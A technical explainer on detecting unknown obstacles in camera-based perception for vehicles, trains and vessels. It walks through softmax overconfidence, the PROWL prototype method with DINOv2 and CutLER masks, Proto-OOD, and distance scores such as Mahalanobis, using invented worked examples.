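# Detecting unknown obstacles without labelled examples of them: prototype and distance methods in safety-critical perception

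## Why a perception model misses objects it was never taught

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model's input is unlike its training data, or unlike the categories those data define. In the perception systems of cars, trains and vessels, the input is a camera image, and the relevant part is often a small region showing an object on the road, track or water. The categories the system has been taught are its known classes, and an object that fits none of them is an unknown object. A detector of unknown objects gives each pixel, object or image an OOD score, which rises as the input becomes less like the known data, and raises a flag where the score passes a chosen threshold. Some detectors learn what to flag from labelled examples of unknown objects, but many use none and only compare the input with what the system has already learned.

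### A pallet on the road

Lost cargo is a good test case. In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) used a stereo camera on a car to record street scenes with 37 types of obstacle. One scene contains a wooden shipping pallet and a football, which are hazards, and a flat piece of wood, which is not.

Suppose the car's segmentation model, a neural network that assigns a class to every pixel, was trained on Cityscapes, the standard collection of annotated street images. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) defined 30 classes for their annotators, then dropped those too rare for the benchmark. The remaining 19 include road, building, car and person, but not pallets. Annotators marked a region "void" when they could not tell what it was, and void regions do not count in training.

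For each pixel the network produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares of 100%. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total over all K classes:

p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_K))

Here s_k is the score of class k and p_k its share. With only three classes, and with invented scores, two pixels might come out like this:

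| Pixel | Road | Car | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare asphalt, scores | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Pallet, scores | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Softmax share, both pixels | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The pallet's score for "road" is half that of real asphalt, yet the output is identical because softmax depends only on the gaps between the scores, which are 4 and 5 in both rows. The output therefore doesn't show that all three of the pallet's scores are low. The three shares must also add up to 100%, so the output cannot indicate "none of these".

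Real networks make this kind of error. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger in a street scene that a then-leading segmentation model labels "person" with high confidence. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, become highly confident on almost any input that is scaled up far enough. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant. When an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, all the multiples past some point lie in one region, where the score of class k has the form α(v_k · x) + a_k. For almost any x, the gaps between scores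 then grow along with α, and the top class's share tends to 100%. (The proof assumes that the linear parts of any two classes differ, which is almost always true of a normally trained network.) Doubling the pallet's invented scores to 12, 4 and 2, for example, raises "road" from 97.6% to 99.96%.

The theorem's relevance to cameras is less clear. Pixel values have a maximum, so nobody can scale up an image's values without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) also argues that low-dimensional illustrations of the problem are misleading. According to the paper, a deep network's confidence reflects both how strongly the features of the training classes are present and how familiar their combination is, so an unfamiliar object can lower it. Softmax confidence is therefore a usable clue,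 and researchers adopted it as their first baseline, but it is not guaranteed to drop for the pallet.

Hein and colleagues also proved an opposite result for networks that compute class scores from distances to stored training points. Far from all of these points, every score approaches zero, so softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K. Softmax on an ordinary network does not guarantee such low confidence far from known data.

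### When the detector draws no box

Many vehicles also use an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and names them. Here the pallet can vanish altogether.

A detector learns from images in which annotators have boxed the objects of interest. Training also includes a background class, which *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) describes as identifying candidate regions that hold no object of interest. But training images contain many things that nobody boxed, and *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) points out that these include unknown objects. If a training image contains an unlabelled pallet and the network proposes a box for it, training counts the box as a mistake. Over many such images, detectors "explicitly learn not to detect unlabeled object classes", as Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues write in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection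 in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026).

A background class also does not reliably stop a detector from giving an unknown object a known label. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) cites earlier work by Dhamija and colleagues, who found that leading detectors often made this error with high confidence, whether or not they had a background class.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a detector reports no boxes at all in images of unknown objects. A detector normally discards boxes whose confidence falls below a set level. When a detector trained on the driving dataset BDD100k ran on a collection of images of other objects, 59% of the images had no boxes left. Most OOD methods for detectors score the boxes that the detector proposes, so they had nothing to score in those images, and the usual measures left those images out.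 The images came from general photo collections, so the 59% does not estimate how often a car on a road would miss an obstacle. Unknown objects that resembled a known class were easier to locate than those that did not, but they were more often mistaken for that class. Objects unlike any known class were seldom mistaken for one.

Ilyas and colleagues tested detectors on 557 real road obstacles. A detector trained only on the known classes drew a box around 142 of them, even when any box counted regardless of its label. VOS, a method that generates artificial outliers in the network's internal representation, found 16. When the researchers instead painted unusual objects into the training images and taught their detector to box them as an extra class, it found 474, but it also drew 471 false boxes, compared with 144 for the detector trained only on the known classes.

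A segmentation model cannot fail in quite this way, since it scores every pixel. But it also scores the pixels of scenery that is not on the class list. In *Finding Dino*, Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2024) consider the main challenge of the field to be telling an unknown object apart from background, meaning anything in the scene that is not relevant. Relevance is not a visual property. In the lost-cargo scene, the flat piece of wood may look as little like asphalt as the pallet does, yet the car can ignore the wood.

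Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) faced the same difficulty when they designed *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a test for unknown objects in street scenes. Mountains, distant water and street lights fell outside the 19 Cityscapes classes, but nobody wanted a warning about them, so the annotators marked them void and the evaluation skips them. Because a vehicle in service has no annotator to do that, they added another task that covers only the road surface and treats any object on it as an obstacle, known or unknown. This also avoids borderline decisions, such as whether a van or a rickshaw belongs to the class "car", but it requires the system to know where the road is.

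### New objects and old objects in fog

An object may look unlike anything in the training data because it is a new kind of object, such as a pallet, or because conditions have changed the appearance of a familiar one, such as a car in thick fog. Researchers call the first case semantic shift and the second, which night or a dirty lens can also cause, covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the probability of each correct label y given the input x, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, the correct label for a car in fog is still "car". Under semantic shift the labels change, for instance because a new class appears.

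A model trained on Cityscapes can encounter both covariate and semantic shifts, because Cordts and colleagues dropped rare classes and deliberately recorded no heavy rain or snow. For such a model, a snow-covered car is a covariate shift, a pallet on a dry street is a semantic shift, and a pallet in the snow is both. A score that measures only how much an input differs from the training data rises in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

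Both kinds of shift differ from leaving the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the car's domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, though the model may fail to learn that sign if only a few training images show it. Lost cargo on an ordinary street in daylight is a similar case, because the cargo is OOD even though the car's designers planned for the location and the weather.

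Collecting pictures of pallets and everything else that falls off lorries would not solve the problem, because the list of possible obstacles has no end. Labelling even a short list takes a lot of work. Each finely annotated Cityscapes image took more than an hour and a half, so the 5,000 of them took over 7,500 hours, for just 30 classes. Hodge and colleagues add that some cases are too dangerous to record or too rare. Blum and colleagues point out that a model given known images A and a large set of unknown objects B may learn to tell A from B rather than A from everything else. If the test objects resemble B, the score will be the same either way. They therefore kept most of their test images secret and planned to paste newly collected objects from the web into street scenes every three months.

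Training on artificial examples can reduce the problem. Ilyas and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a list of objects unusual in street scenes and used an image generator to add them to such scenes. The detector trained on these images transferred to real obstacles. They note that such methods are known to perform worse when the training outliers do not resemble the objects encountered later, though in their own experiments accurate bounding boxes mattered more than the number or kind of generated objects.

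### From odd images to unknown objects

Early research scored whole images. A typical experiment tested whether a classifier's confidence could separate images in the small dataset it was trained on from those in another, such as photographs of animals and vehicles from house numbers. These experiments produced most of the basic scores, including softmax confidence and distances between features, but most of a street scene with a pallet in it looks ordinary. In 2016, Pinggera and colleagues used stereo geometry instead, arguing that common learning methods have difficulty with objects of unknown type. Blum and colleagues applied the image-level scores to individual pixels and concluded that none was accurate enough for safety-critical use. Chan and colleagues then supplied real photographs with a wider range of objects. Later methods score whole regions because scores for single pixels tend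 to be noisy along object borders. For detectors, *Open-set object detection* (2024) distinguishes methods that only relabel existing boxes as known or unknown from methods that also try to locate unknown objects. Most recently, the source of the features has changed.

### Features, frozen networks and cosine similarity

A neural network converts an image, or a patch of one, into a feature vector, which is a list of typically hundreds of numbers. Patches that the network processes as similar get similar vectors. A network trained only on street scenes is unlikely to learn to represent objects that its training never rewarded it for distinguishing. A foundation model is a network trained on a large and varied collection of images. DINOv2, a common choice, was trained on 142 million images without human labels. A model is called frozen when developers use it without further training.

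To compare two feature vectors a and b, many methods use cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. Dividing it by the denominator, the product of their lengths, gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, prefer this measure partly because direction often carries more information than length in such vectors, and partly because several foundation models are already trained with it.

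In the pallet example, suppose each known class has one stored vector, called a prototype, made up of four invented numbers: road (1, 0, 0, 0), car (0, 1, 0, 0) and person (0, 0, 1, 0). A patch of asphalt with invented features (9, 1, 1, 1) has a similarity of 0.98 to road. A patch of the pallet with features (2, 1, 1, 5) has a similarity of 0.36 to road and 0.18 to each of the others. Road is still the closest class, but unlike softmax shares, similarities have no fixed sum, so they can all be low together. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the pallet patch.

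The example works because the invented pallet has a large fourth number that no prototype shares. A real network might place slatted wood close to "fence", and the formula would not prevent this. The network has also very probably seen pallets among its 142 million training images. The pallet is OOD only relative to the known classes, and having seen many pallets may help the network distinguish them from asphalt.

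### What "without labels" still requires

Researchers in this field use terms like "unsupervised" and "zero-shot" loosely. Keser and colleagues call their method unsupervised, while Hodge and colleagues classify methods that learn from known data alone, and those built on foundation models, as semi-supervised. Comparing detectors by what a developer has to supply is more useful. These requirements can be ranked from least to most demanding, and a single detector can have several of them.

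The first kind of supervision is labels for the known classes across thousands of images. Any method that computes its out-of-distribution (OOD) score from a Cityscapes segmentation model depends on these labels, even if it was never trained on an unknown object. Auxiliary outliers, which are training images of objects outside the known classes, are a separate kind of supervision. A detector that uses them has been trained on examples of unknown objects, whether those objects were real or painted into the image.

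The next form of supervision is training on the target domain, which need not involve labels. STEGO, a method that groups similar pixels into regions, must train on images from each new domain, but those images need no annotation. Strictly, "zero-shot" means that a method skips this training, though it may still need other forms of supervision. PROWL, the prototype method of Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, has "Without Labels" in its full name but still uses sample masks that outline about 5 to 20 objects for each known class.

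Detecting unknown obstacles also requires a list of known classes, which determines what counts as unknown. For scenes at sea, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues list only sky and sea, so everything else counts as unknown, including other boats. If a railway list leaves out vegetation, every hedge becomes a candidate obstacle.

Finally, methods differ in the images they use to set the threshold. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues set their default threshold with unused images from the training data. Keser and colleagues, whose monitor judges whole images, choose theirs with a few known and a few OOD samples. A detector trained without unknown examples can therefore still need them to set its threshold.

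## How prototype matching finds unknown objects

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues presented PROWL (PRototype-based zero-shot OOD detection Without Labels) at WACV, a computer vision conference, in 2025. PROWL stores the features of a few sample objects from each known class. It then compares the features at every pixel of a new image with the stored ones and flags the pixels that match none of them well. A separate network outlines candidate objects, and PROWL reports a candidate if it has flagged most of the pixels inside the outline.

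### Building the prototype bank

Someone who knows the domain first lists K known classes. For roads, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues used the 19 Cityscapes classes. Their railway list has six: train car, platform, rail, fence, person and pole. In one example, PROWL flags both a dinosaur and a passenger car because neither is on that list.

The developer then picks L sample objects for each class from annotated training images. The paper used 20 per class for roads and about 10 for railways and the sea. A human annotator has already outlined each of these objects, and the outline serves as a mask s, which is 1 inside the object and 0 outside. The developer blanks out the rest of the image, runs it through DINOv2 and averages the resulting features z over the object:

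z_o = mean(z × s)

The formula doesn't specify whether the mean is taken over the object or over the whole image, including the zeros. The choice doesn't matter here because it changes only the vector's length, and cosine similarity doesn't depend on length.

Each averaged vector becomes one prototype. PROWL keeps all L prototypes for a class in a list, p_k, instead of merging them into one vector, so the road bank holds up to 19 × 20 = 380 vectors. Merging can make an unfamiliar object match a class better than a real member of that class does. Suppose features have two numbers, and the class "car" has one prototype at (1, 0), a saloon from behind, and one at (0, 1), a van from the side. Merging them gives (0.5, 0.5). Another saloon with features (1, 0) has a similarity of only 0.71 to this merged vector, while an unfamiliar object with features (1, 1) has a similarity of 1. If PROWL takes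 the best match from the list instead, the saloon scores 1 and the unfamiliar object 0.71.

PROWL still averages within each object, so a car's prototype blends tyres, glass and paintwork. A patch that shows only a tyre may match it less well than expected.

Errors in the masks also end up in the prototypes. The Cityscapes road masks that PROWL used included part of the recording car with its Mercedes logo, and Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that PROWL therefore labelled the car's bonnet as road. This error is harmless because the bonnet is always in view, but PROWL might also label an obstacle with similar features, such as a sheet of polished metal, as road.

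### Scoring each pixel

The version of DINOv2 in PROWL divides an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a feature vector for each. PROWL's formulas treat every pixel as having a vector of its own. For the pixel in row i and column j, the similarity to class k is the best match among that class's prototypes:

h_k[i,j] = max of cos(z[i,j], p) over all prototypes p in p_k

Calculating this everywhere in the image produces one heatmap per class. The highest of the K values at a pixel is its best similarity, v, and the class that achieves it is the pixel's provisional label, y:

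v[i,j] = max over k of h_k[i,j]

y[i,j] = the class k with the highest h_k[i,j]

So PROWL also produces a rough segmentation of the known classes along the way.

Because v is a maximum, adding a prototype can raise it but never lower it. The length of the class list is therefore a trade-off. If the developer adds "fence" to the list, fences stop looking unfamiliar, but a slatted wooden pallet may now match a fence prototype too.

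PROWL next rescales the best similarities to run from 0 to 1 and inverts them, so that a high number means an unfamiliar pixel:

w[i,j] = 1 − (v[i,j] − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

Here v_min and v_max are the lowest and highest values of v. PROWL uses w as its OOD score and flags a pixel when w exceeds a threshold, 0.55 by default.

Take an image with only four patches and invented best similarities. With the obstacle present, v runs from 0.35 to 0.92, a range of 0.57. The patch of vegetation, for instance, scores 1 − (0.70 − 0.35) / 0.57 = 0.39. The last column shows the scores for the same scene once someone has removed the obstacle:

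| Patch | Best similarity v | Score w | Score w without the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Vegetation | 0.70 | 0.39 | 1 |
| Obstacle | 0.35 | 1 | (absent) |

In the first image, PROWL correctly flags only the obstacle. In the second, it flags the vegetation, even though this is a known class and has not changed, because the least familiar patch in an image always scores 1.

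### What the rescaling does

All this assumes that v_min and v_max come from the image being scored. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues never write "per image" and name no public code that would confirm it, but this is the natural reading because they define v for a single input image and the formula takes the minimum and maximum of v. Taking the two values from a whole test set would also be impossible in a moving vehicle, because it would have to score each image before capturing the later ones.

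If the rescaling is per image, PROWL flags at least one pixel in every image before the masks are applied, even when the road is empty. The only exception is an image whose pixels all have the same best similarity, which makes the formula divide by zero. Such rescaling also gives the most familiar pixel in each image a score of 0, even if that pixel belongs to an obstacle that fills the whole view.

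Rearranging the formula makes the effect easier to see. With a threshold of 0.55, PROWL flags a pixel when

v < v_min + 0.45 × (v_max − v_min)

In the example, the fixed threshold of 0.55 corresponds to a similarity of 0.61 with the obstacle present and 0.80 without it, so the similarity cut-off varies from image to image.

This can cause misses as well as false alarms. If the obstacle were instead a pallet with a best similarity of 0.60, it would be the least familiar patch and score 1. Adding a fifth patch with a similarity of 0.10, perhaps from glare on the lens, would widen the range to 0.82 and lower the pallet's score to 0.39, so PROWL would no longer flag it. A real image has thousands of patches, and a single odd one sets v_min.

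Per-image rescaling does have an advantage, however. Suppose fog lowers all four similarities in the table by 0.2. The minimum and maximum fall by the same amount, so the scores don't change and the obstacle is still the only flag. With a minimum and maximum fixed in advance, an empty road could produce no flags, but the same fog would raise every score by 0.35 in this example, and vegetation would cross the threshold. Real fog is unlikely to lower all similarities equally, and the paper does not compare the two kinds of rescaling, so it is unclear how much the choice matters on real footage.

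Sinhamahapatra and colleagues report stray detections when they run PROWL without masks on ordinary images. They attribute these to classifying each pixel separately and, on railways, to scenery missing from the class list. Per-image rescaling would also produce stray detections, and the published examples aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

### From pixels to objects

To clean up the pixel flags, PROWL takes foreground masks from another network. A foreground mask outlines a candidate object without naming its class. PROWL counts the flagged pixels inside each mask m and reports the whole mask if they form a majority:

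(pixels in m with w > 0.55) / (all pixels in m) > 1/2

Suppose a mask covers a pallet with 400 pixels, and PROWL has flagged 260 of them. That is 65%, so all 400 pixels are reported as one object. Another 60 flagged pixels, scattered over the asphalt, lie in no mask and are dropped. This gives a cleaner outline and, where the masks separate individual objects, a count of them.

The masks also hide much of the rescaling problem. In the image without an obstacle, the vegetation scored 1, but PROWL reports nothing if the vegetation has no mask. A car with an unusual shape does have a mask. If it is the least familiar thing in the scene, most of its pixels may exceed the threshold, and PROWL may report it as an unknown object.

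The same mechanism makes up for gaps in the class list. Vegetation is not on PROWL's railway list, so without masks the method flags it. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that with masks it was no longer flagged, because the mask network treated the distant greenery in their test images as background. A car, also missing from the list, did get a mask, and PROWL reported it. The mask network in effect determined which unlisted objects PROWL reported. It had no information about railways, so this depended on what it had learned to outline.

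### How CutLER learns to outline objects

PROWL gets its masks mainly from CutLER, a detector that learns to find objects without human labels. Wang, Girdhar and colleagues (2023) trained it on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet in *Cut and Learn for Unsupervised Object Detection and Instance Segmentation*. *Segment Anything without Supervision* (2024) describes its starting masks as pseudo-labels because a program, not a human annotator, generates them.

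That program, MaskCut, resizes a photograph to 480 by 480 pixels and divides it into 3,600 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, supplies a feature vector for each patch, and MaskCut computes the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors. It then sets similarities above a low threshold (0.15 worked best) to 1 and the rest to almost 0.

MaskCut next applies Normalized Cuts, an older technique for dividing a set of points into two groups. The aim is to sever as little similarity as possible between the groups, relative to each group's total similarity to all points. An approximate solution comes from the equation

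(D − W)x = λDx

where W is the table of similarities, D is a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each patch's similarities, and x assigns one number to each patch. The smallest possible λ is 0, but its x has the same number for every patch and so doesn't divide anything. The x that belongs to the second-smallest λ does.

For example, suppose an image has three patches of asphalt and one of a pallet. After rounding, the asphalt patches have a similarity of 1 to one another and almost 0 to the pallet. The solution is approximately x = (1, 1, 1, −9), with the pallet last. MaskCut splits the patches at the mean, −1.5, so the asphalt falls above it and the pallet below.

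MaskCut then chooses which group is the object using two criteria. The first favours the group containing the patch with the largest number in x, ignoring the sign. In the example, that group is the pallet. The second is that an object should include fewer than two of the image's four corners. The corner criterion suits a photograph of a dog on a lawn, but it would fail for a lorry so close to the camera that it fills the lower half of the picture. MaskCut then removes the object's patches from the comparison and repeats the process, producing up to three masks per photograph.

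Wang and colleagues then trained an ordinary detector on these masks, with one change that bears directly on unknown obstacles. MaskCut finds at most three objects per photograph, and standard training would teach the detector to ignore the rest. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the usual penalty for proposals that barely overlap any existing mask. They call this DropLoss:

loss(r) = standard loss(r) if the overlap is above 0.01, otherwise 0

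The overlap is the area that the proposed region r shares with its best-matching mask, divided by the area the two cover together. This training does not penalise the detector for proposing a region around a pallet that MaskCut missed.

Finally, the detector was trained three more times, each time with its own confident predictions added as labels. The masks improved at each round, and the finished detector outlined some objects in everyday photographs that human annotators had missed. These included a streetlight and a clock tower, though neither would be an obstacle for a car. CutLER detects things that stand out as objects, and comparing them with the prototypes then separates out the familiar ones.

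CutLER does not seem to depend on training photographs that show a prominent object, as ImageNet's usually do. When Wang and colleagues trained both DINO and CutLER on YFCC, a collection without that bias, performance fell only slightly. It fell much further when DINO and CutLER were trained on different collections. These results offer some reassurance about the style of the training photographs for railway or harbour use, but the test images were everyday photographs, not scenes from either setting.

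### How STEGO divides up the whole image

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also tried masks from STEGO, which assigns every pixel in an image to a group. Hamilton, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced STEGO in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation by Distilling Feature Correspondences*. They trained a small network on top of a frozen DINO network to convert each feature vector into a shorter one, aiming to make vectors for the same kind of surface cluster tightly together.

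Training compares patches from two images. F is the cosine similarity of two patches' DINO features, and S is the similarity of their new, shorter vectors. In simplified form, the training loss is

loss = −Σ (F − b) × max(S, 0)

where the sum runs over all pairs of patches and b is a setting. Say b is 0.3. For two patches of road with F = 0.8, the term is −0.5 × S, so training reduces the loss by increasing S, which pulls the short vectors together. For road and sky with F = 0.1, the term is +0.2 × S, and training pushes S down to 0. The full version first subtracts an average from F, because without this step small objects tend to drift apart instead of clustering.

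Hamilton and colleagues drew these pairs from within one image, from an image and one of its seven nearest neighbours, and from randomly chosen images. After training, k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, groups the short vectors around a fixed number of centres. A last step aligns the groups' borders with edges and colours in the image. Training took under two hours on one graphics processor, but STEGO must be retrained for every domain, so Sinhamahapatra and colleagues left it out of their railway tests.

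Unlike CutLER, STEGO assigns every pixel to a group, including pixels of road and sky, so an obstacle always lies in some region but may not have its own. The groups reflect what was common in the training images, and lost cargo is rare. If STEGO puts the pallet's pixels in the same region as the surrounding road, the vote includes both, and the road's pixels will outnumber the pallet's. STEGO also groups pixels by kind rather than by individual object, so two dogs side by side can form one region.

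### Objects without a mask

When PROWL uses CutLER's masks, it cannot report an object that has no mask, even if it correctly scores the object's pixels as unfamiliar. Detectors that draw no box around an unknown object have the same weakness. CutLER should be less prone to it, because DropLoss removes one reason detectors ignore unlabelled objects, but it can still miss them.

Size is the most obvious difficulty. In Wang and colleagues' own tests on everyday photographs, CutLER was far worse at finding small objects than large ones. Lost cargo is small in the image while there is still plenty of time to brake. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a plausible figure for a road camera, a pallet 1.2 metres wide is 2,000 × 1.2 / 100 = 24 pixels wide at 100 metres. That is less than two DINOv2 patches, so even the pixel scores would depend on very few feature vectors.

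CutLER assigns each mask a confidence score, and PROWL discards masks that score below a threshold, 0.2 by default. Lowering the threshold keeps more small objects but also more spurious outlines, and the best threshold varied with obstacle size. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also report that PROWL often failed in dark scenes where foreground objects were hard to see.

PROWL can also miss an obstacle that has a mask, if the mask covers something else too. For example, a pallet of 400 pixels, all correctly flagged, might lie against a parked car of 2,000 pixels. If CutLER draws one mask around both, only 17% of the mask's pixels are flagged, and PROWL reports nothing. A developer could add a second kind of warning for large patches of flagged pixels that have no mask or make up only a minority of one. This would bring back some of the false alarms that the masks were meant to remove.

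### The labels PROWL still uses

PROWL needs human labels for the known classes, but not for unknown objects. A person must outline each object used to build the prototypes and assign its class. This means 380 outlined objects for roads (20 for each of 19 classes) and around 60 for railways (about 10 for each of six classes). PROWL is "Without Labels" in the sense that it has no training of its own, and DINOv2 and CutLER, the models it uses, both learned without human annotations.

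That is far less than the thousands of fully annotated images used to train a Cityscapes segmentation model. Someone could outline 60 objects for a new domain in an afternoon or two. The class list is also human input, and it probably matters more than the outlines.

PROWL has a default threshold, but for some comparisons in their preprint, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues used the threshold that worked best on each validation set. Finding that threshold requires images in which someone has already outlined the unknown objects. A team deploying PROWL on a new railway line would not have such images unless it first staged obstacles or painted them into images.

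### Prototypes learned in training

Other methods build their prototypes while a detector is training, so the prototypes and the features they summarise develop together, and the features adapt to the known classes. However, this training requires a box and a class name for every object of the known classes in the training set. *Proto-OOD* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) adds such a method to RT-DETR, a detector that draws boxes around objects.

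For each detected object, a small network compresses the detector's features into a shorter vector r. Proto-OOD keeps a single prototype per class, p_c, and updates it as a running average whenever it encounters an object of class c:

p_c ← α p_c + (1 − α) r

The factor α determines how slowly the prototype changes. Vectors from early in training represent the classes poorly, so the method starts collecting vectors only after 40 passes through the data on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and after 25 on the driving dataset BDD100k.

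A single prototype works well only if each class forms one compact cluster. PROWL cannot enforce this with frozen features, which is why its list of samples is useful. Proto-OOD adds a contrastive loss, which rewards the network for placing objects of the same class close together and other objects far away. For an object i it is

loss_i = −log( Σ_same e^(cos(r_i, r_j)/0.2) / Σ_all e^(cos(r_i, r_j)/0.2) )

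where the upper sum covers the other objects j of the same class and the lower sum covers all other objects. If a car has a similarity of 0.9 to another car and 0.5 to a person, the loss is about 0.13. If training reduces the similarity to the person to 0, the loss falls to about 0.01.

Cosine similarity is only half of Proto-OOD's final score. The other half comes from a second small network, which takes an object's vector and a prototype and outputs a number s, which is higher the better they belong together. To learn this, it needs examples that do not belong. Chen and colleagues generate these artificially by mixing prototypes into the vector of a real object:

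r′ = r + Σ_j C_j p_j

The weights C_j add up to 1 and are larger for classes that the object does not resemble. With two classes, a car that has a similarity of 0.9 to "car" and 0.1 to "person" gets a weight of 0.40 for "car" and 0.60 for "person". This produces a car vector with a large person component, which the second network learns to reject.

These artificial outliers require no images of unknown objects because they are made entirely from the known classes. But if a pallet's features differ from those of cars and people in a direction found in neither class, no mixture of cars and people will contain that direction. The network may still reject the pallet, but its training gives no direct evidence that it will. In Chen and colleagues' own tests on VOC, adding the contrastive loss improved detection, and adding the artificial outliers improved it a little further.

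The final score multiplies the two parts, and a low value means that the object is unknown:

E = e^(cos(r, p)) × s

Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the first factor lies between 0.37 and 2.72. The second factor, s, lies between 0.5 and 1 because the published formula applies a sigmoid function to a number that is never negative. The sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5 and large numbers into almost 1. A vector with a similarity of 0.9 to its prototype scores 2.34 if s is 0.95 and 1.23 if s is 0.5. A vector with a similarity of only 0.2 would score about 1.2 if its s were close to 1. The learned network can therefore outweigh a large difference in similarity, so the quality of its artificial training examples matters.

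Proto-OOD also scores only the boxes that its detector draws. That detector learned from a fixed set of labelled classes in the usual way, without anything like DropLoss, so it may draw no box around a pallet. The published evaluation does not test this weakness. On images of known objects, Chen and colleagues keep only the K highest-scoring boxes, where K is the number of objects that annotators marked in the image. They do this to exclude mistakes that would otherwise count as known objects, such as a rail that an earlier method's detector labelled "boat". A vehicle has no annotations to supply K, so its OOD detector must handle such mistakes too.

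Adding a known class also takes less work with PROWL than with Proto-OOD. To add wheelbarrows, a railway operator using PROWL would outline about 10 of them and run DINOv2 a few times. With Proto-OOD, the operator would have to draw boxes around the wheelbarrows throughout the training images and retrain the model.

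## How distance and density scores work

PROWL's search for the best-matching prototype is also a search for the nearest one. If two feature vectors a and b both have length 1, half their squared distance equals one minus their cosine similarity:

½ ‖a − b‖² = 1 − cos(a, b)

In the pallet example, the asphalt patch had a similarity of 0.98 to the road prototype and the pallet patch had a similarity of 0.36. With the vectors scaled to length 1, these correspond to distances of 0.2 and 1.13. Higher similarity means a smaller distance, so finding the most similar prototype in PROWL's bank is a nearest-neighbour search over a small set of averaged examples.

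Other detectors store far more of the known data, or summarise it by its centre, spread or probability density. Their formulas don't require examples of unknown objects, but each depends on an assumption about how the known data is arranged.

### Similarity to the average feature

The cheapest score compares a new image with a single vector. Keser and colleagues average the features f_1 to f_n of all n training images and compute the cosine similarity of a new image's features f to that average:

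f_mean = (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n) / n

similarity = cos(f, f_mean)

A frozen foundation model converts each training image into a feature vector, and these vectors are averaged without using class labels. The vehicle stores only the average and computes its cosine similarity to the feature vector of each new image. A low similarity suggests that the image is out-of-distribution (OOD). The storage and computation needed for this comparison don't grow with the number of training images.

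A slower version computes the cosine similarity to every training image and averages the results. If all features have length 1, this average equals f · f_mean. The fast version divides f · f_mean by the length of f_mean, which is the same for every new image, so both versions rank new images identically. Averaging the similarities to thousands of images therefore measures only how well a new image matches their mean feature.

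If the known data form two clusters, such as city streets and forest roads, an unfamiliar image can match their average better than the known images do, as with the merged car prototype in the previous section.

### Mahalanobis distance

Even a single cluster is rarely round. Patches of asphalt may vary a lot in brightness but little in texture, so a given difference in texture is more suspicious than the same difference in brightness. Mahalanobis distance allows for this by measuring each difference relative to the usual spread in that direction.

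The developer first computes the mean μ_c of each known class c. A covariance matrix S then describes the spread around these means, with each feature's variance on the diagonal and the tendency of two features to vary together in the other entries. All classes share one matrix:

S = (1/N) Σ (z_i − μ_c(i)) (z_i − μ_c(i))ᵀ

D_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

OOD score = the smallest D_c(z) over all classes

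The sum runs over all N training examples, c(i) is the class of example i, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. D_c is a squared distance. The vehicle has to store the class means and the inverse matrix S⁻¹.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace this detector to a 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues. The detector needs class labels to compute the means, and Müller and Hein also take the features from classifiers trained on labelled examples of the known classes.

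For example, suppose features have two numbers, brightness and texture, and the class "road" has its mean at (0, 0). Road patches have a variance of 9 in brightness and 1 in texture, and the two don't vary together. All numbers are invented:

| Patch | Features | Squared Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis, road's own covariance | Mahalanobis, shared covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlit asphalt | (4, 0) | 16 | 16/9 = 1.8 | 16/5 = 3.2 |
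| Pallet | (0, 3) | 9 | 9/1 = 9 | 9/5 = 1.8 |

Euclidean distance places the asphalt further from the road's mean than the pallet. Mahalanobis distance reverses the order because the asphalt's brightness of 4 is common for road, while the pallet's texture of 3 is uncommon.

The last column shows how a shared matrix can fail. Suppose the class "vegetation" has a mean far away at (20, 20), equally many examples, and the opposite spread, with a variance of 1 in brightness and 9 in texture. The shared matrix averages the two classes and has a variance of 5 in both directions. It fits neither class, so the asphalt again scores as more unusual than the pallet. Separate matrices would avoid this, but a matrix for 1,024 features can't be inverted unless it is estimated from more than 1,024 examples, and rare classes may not have that many.

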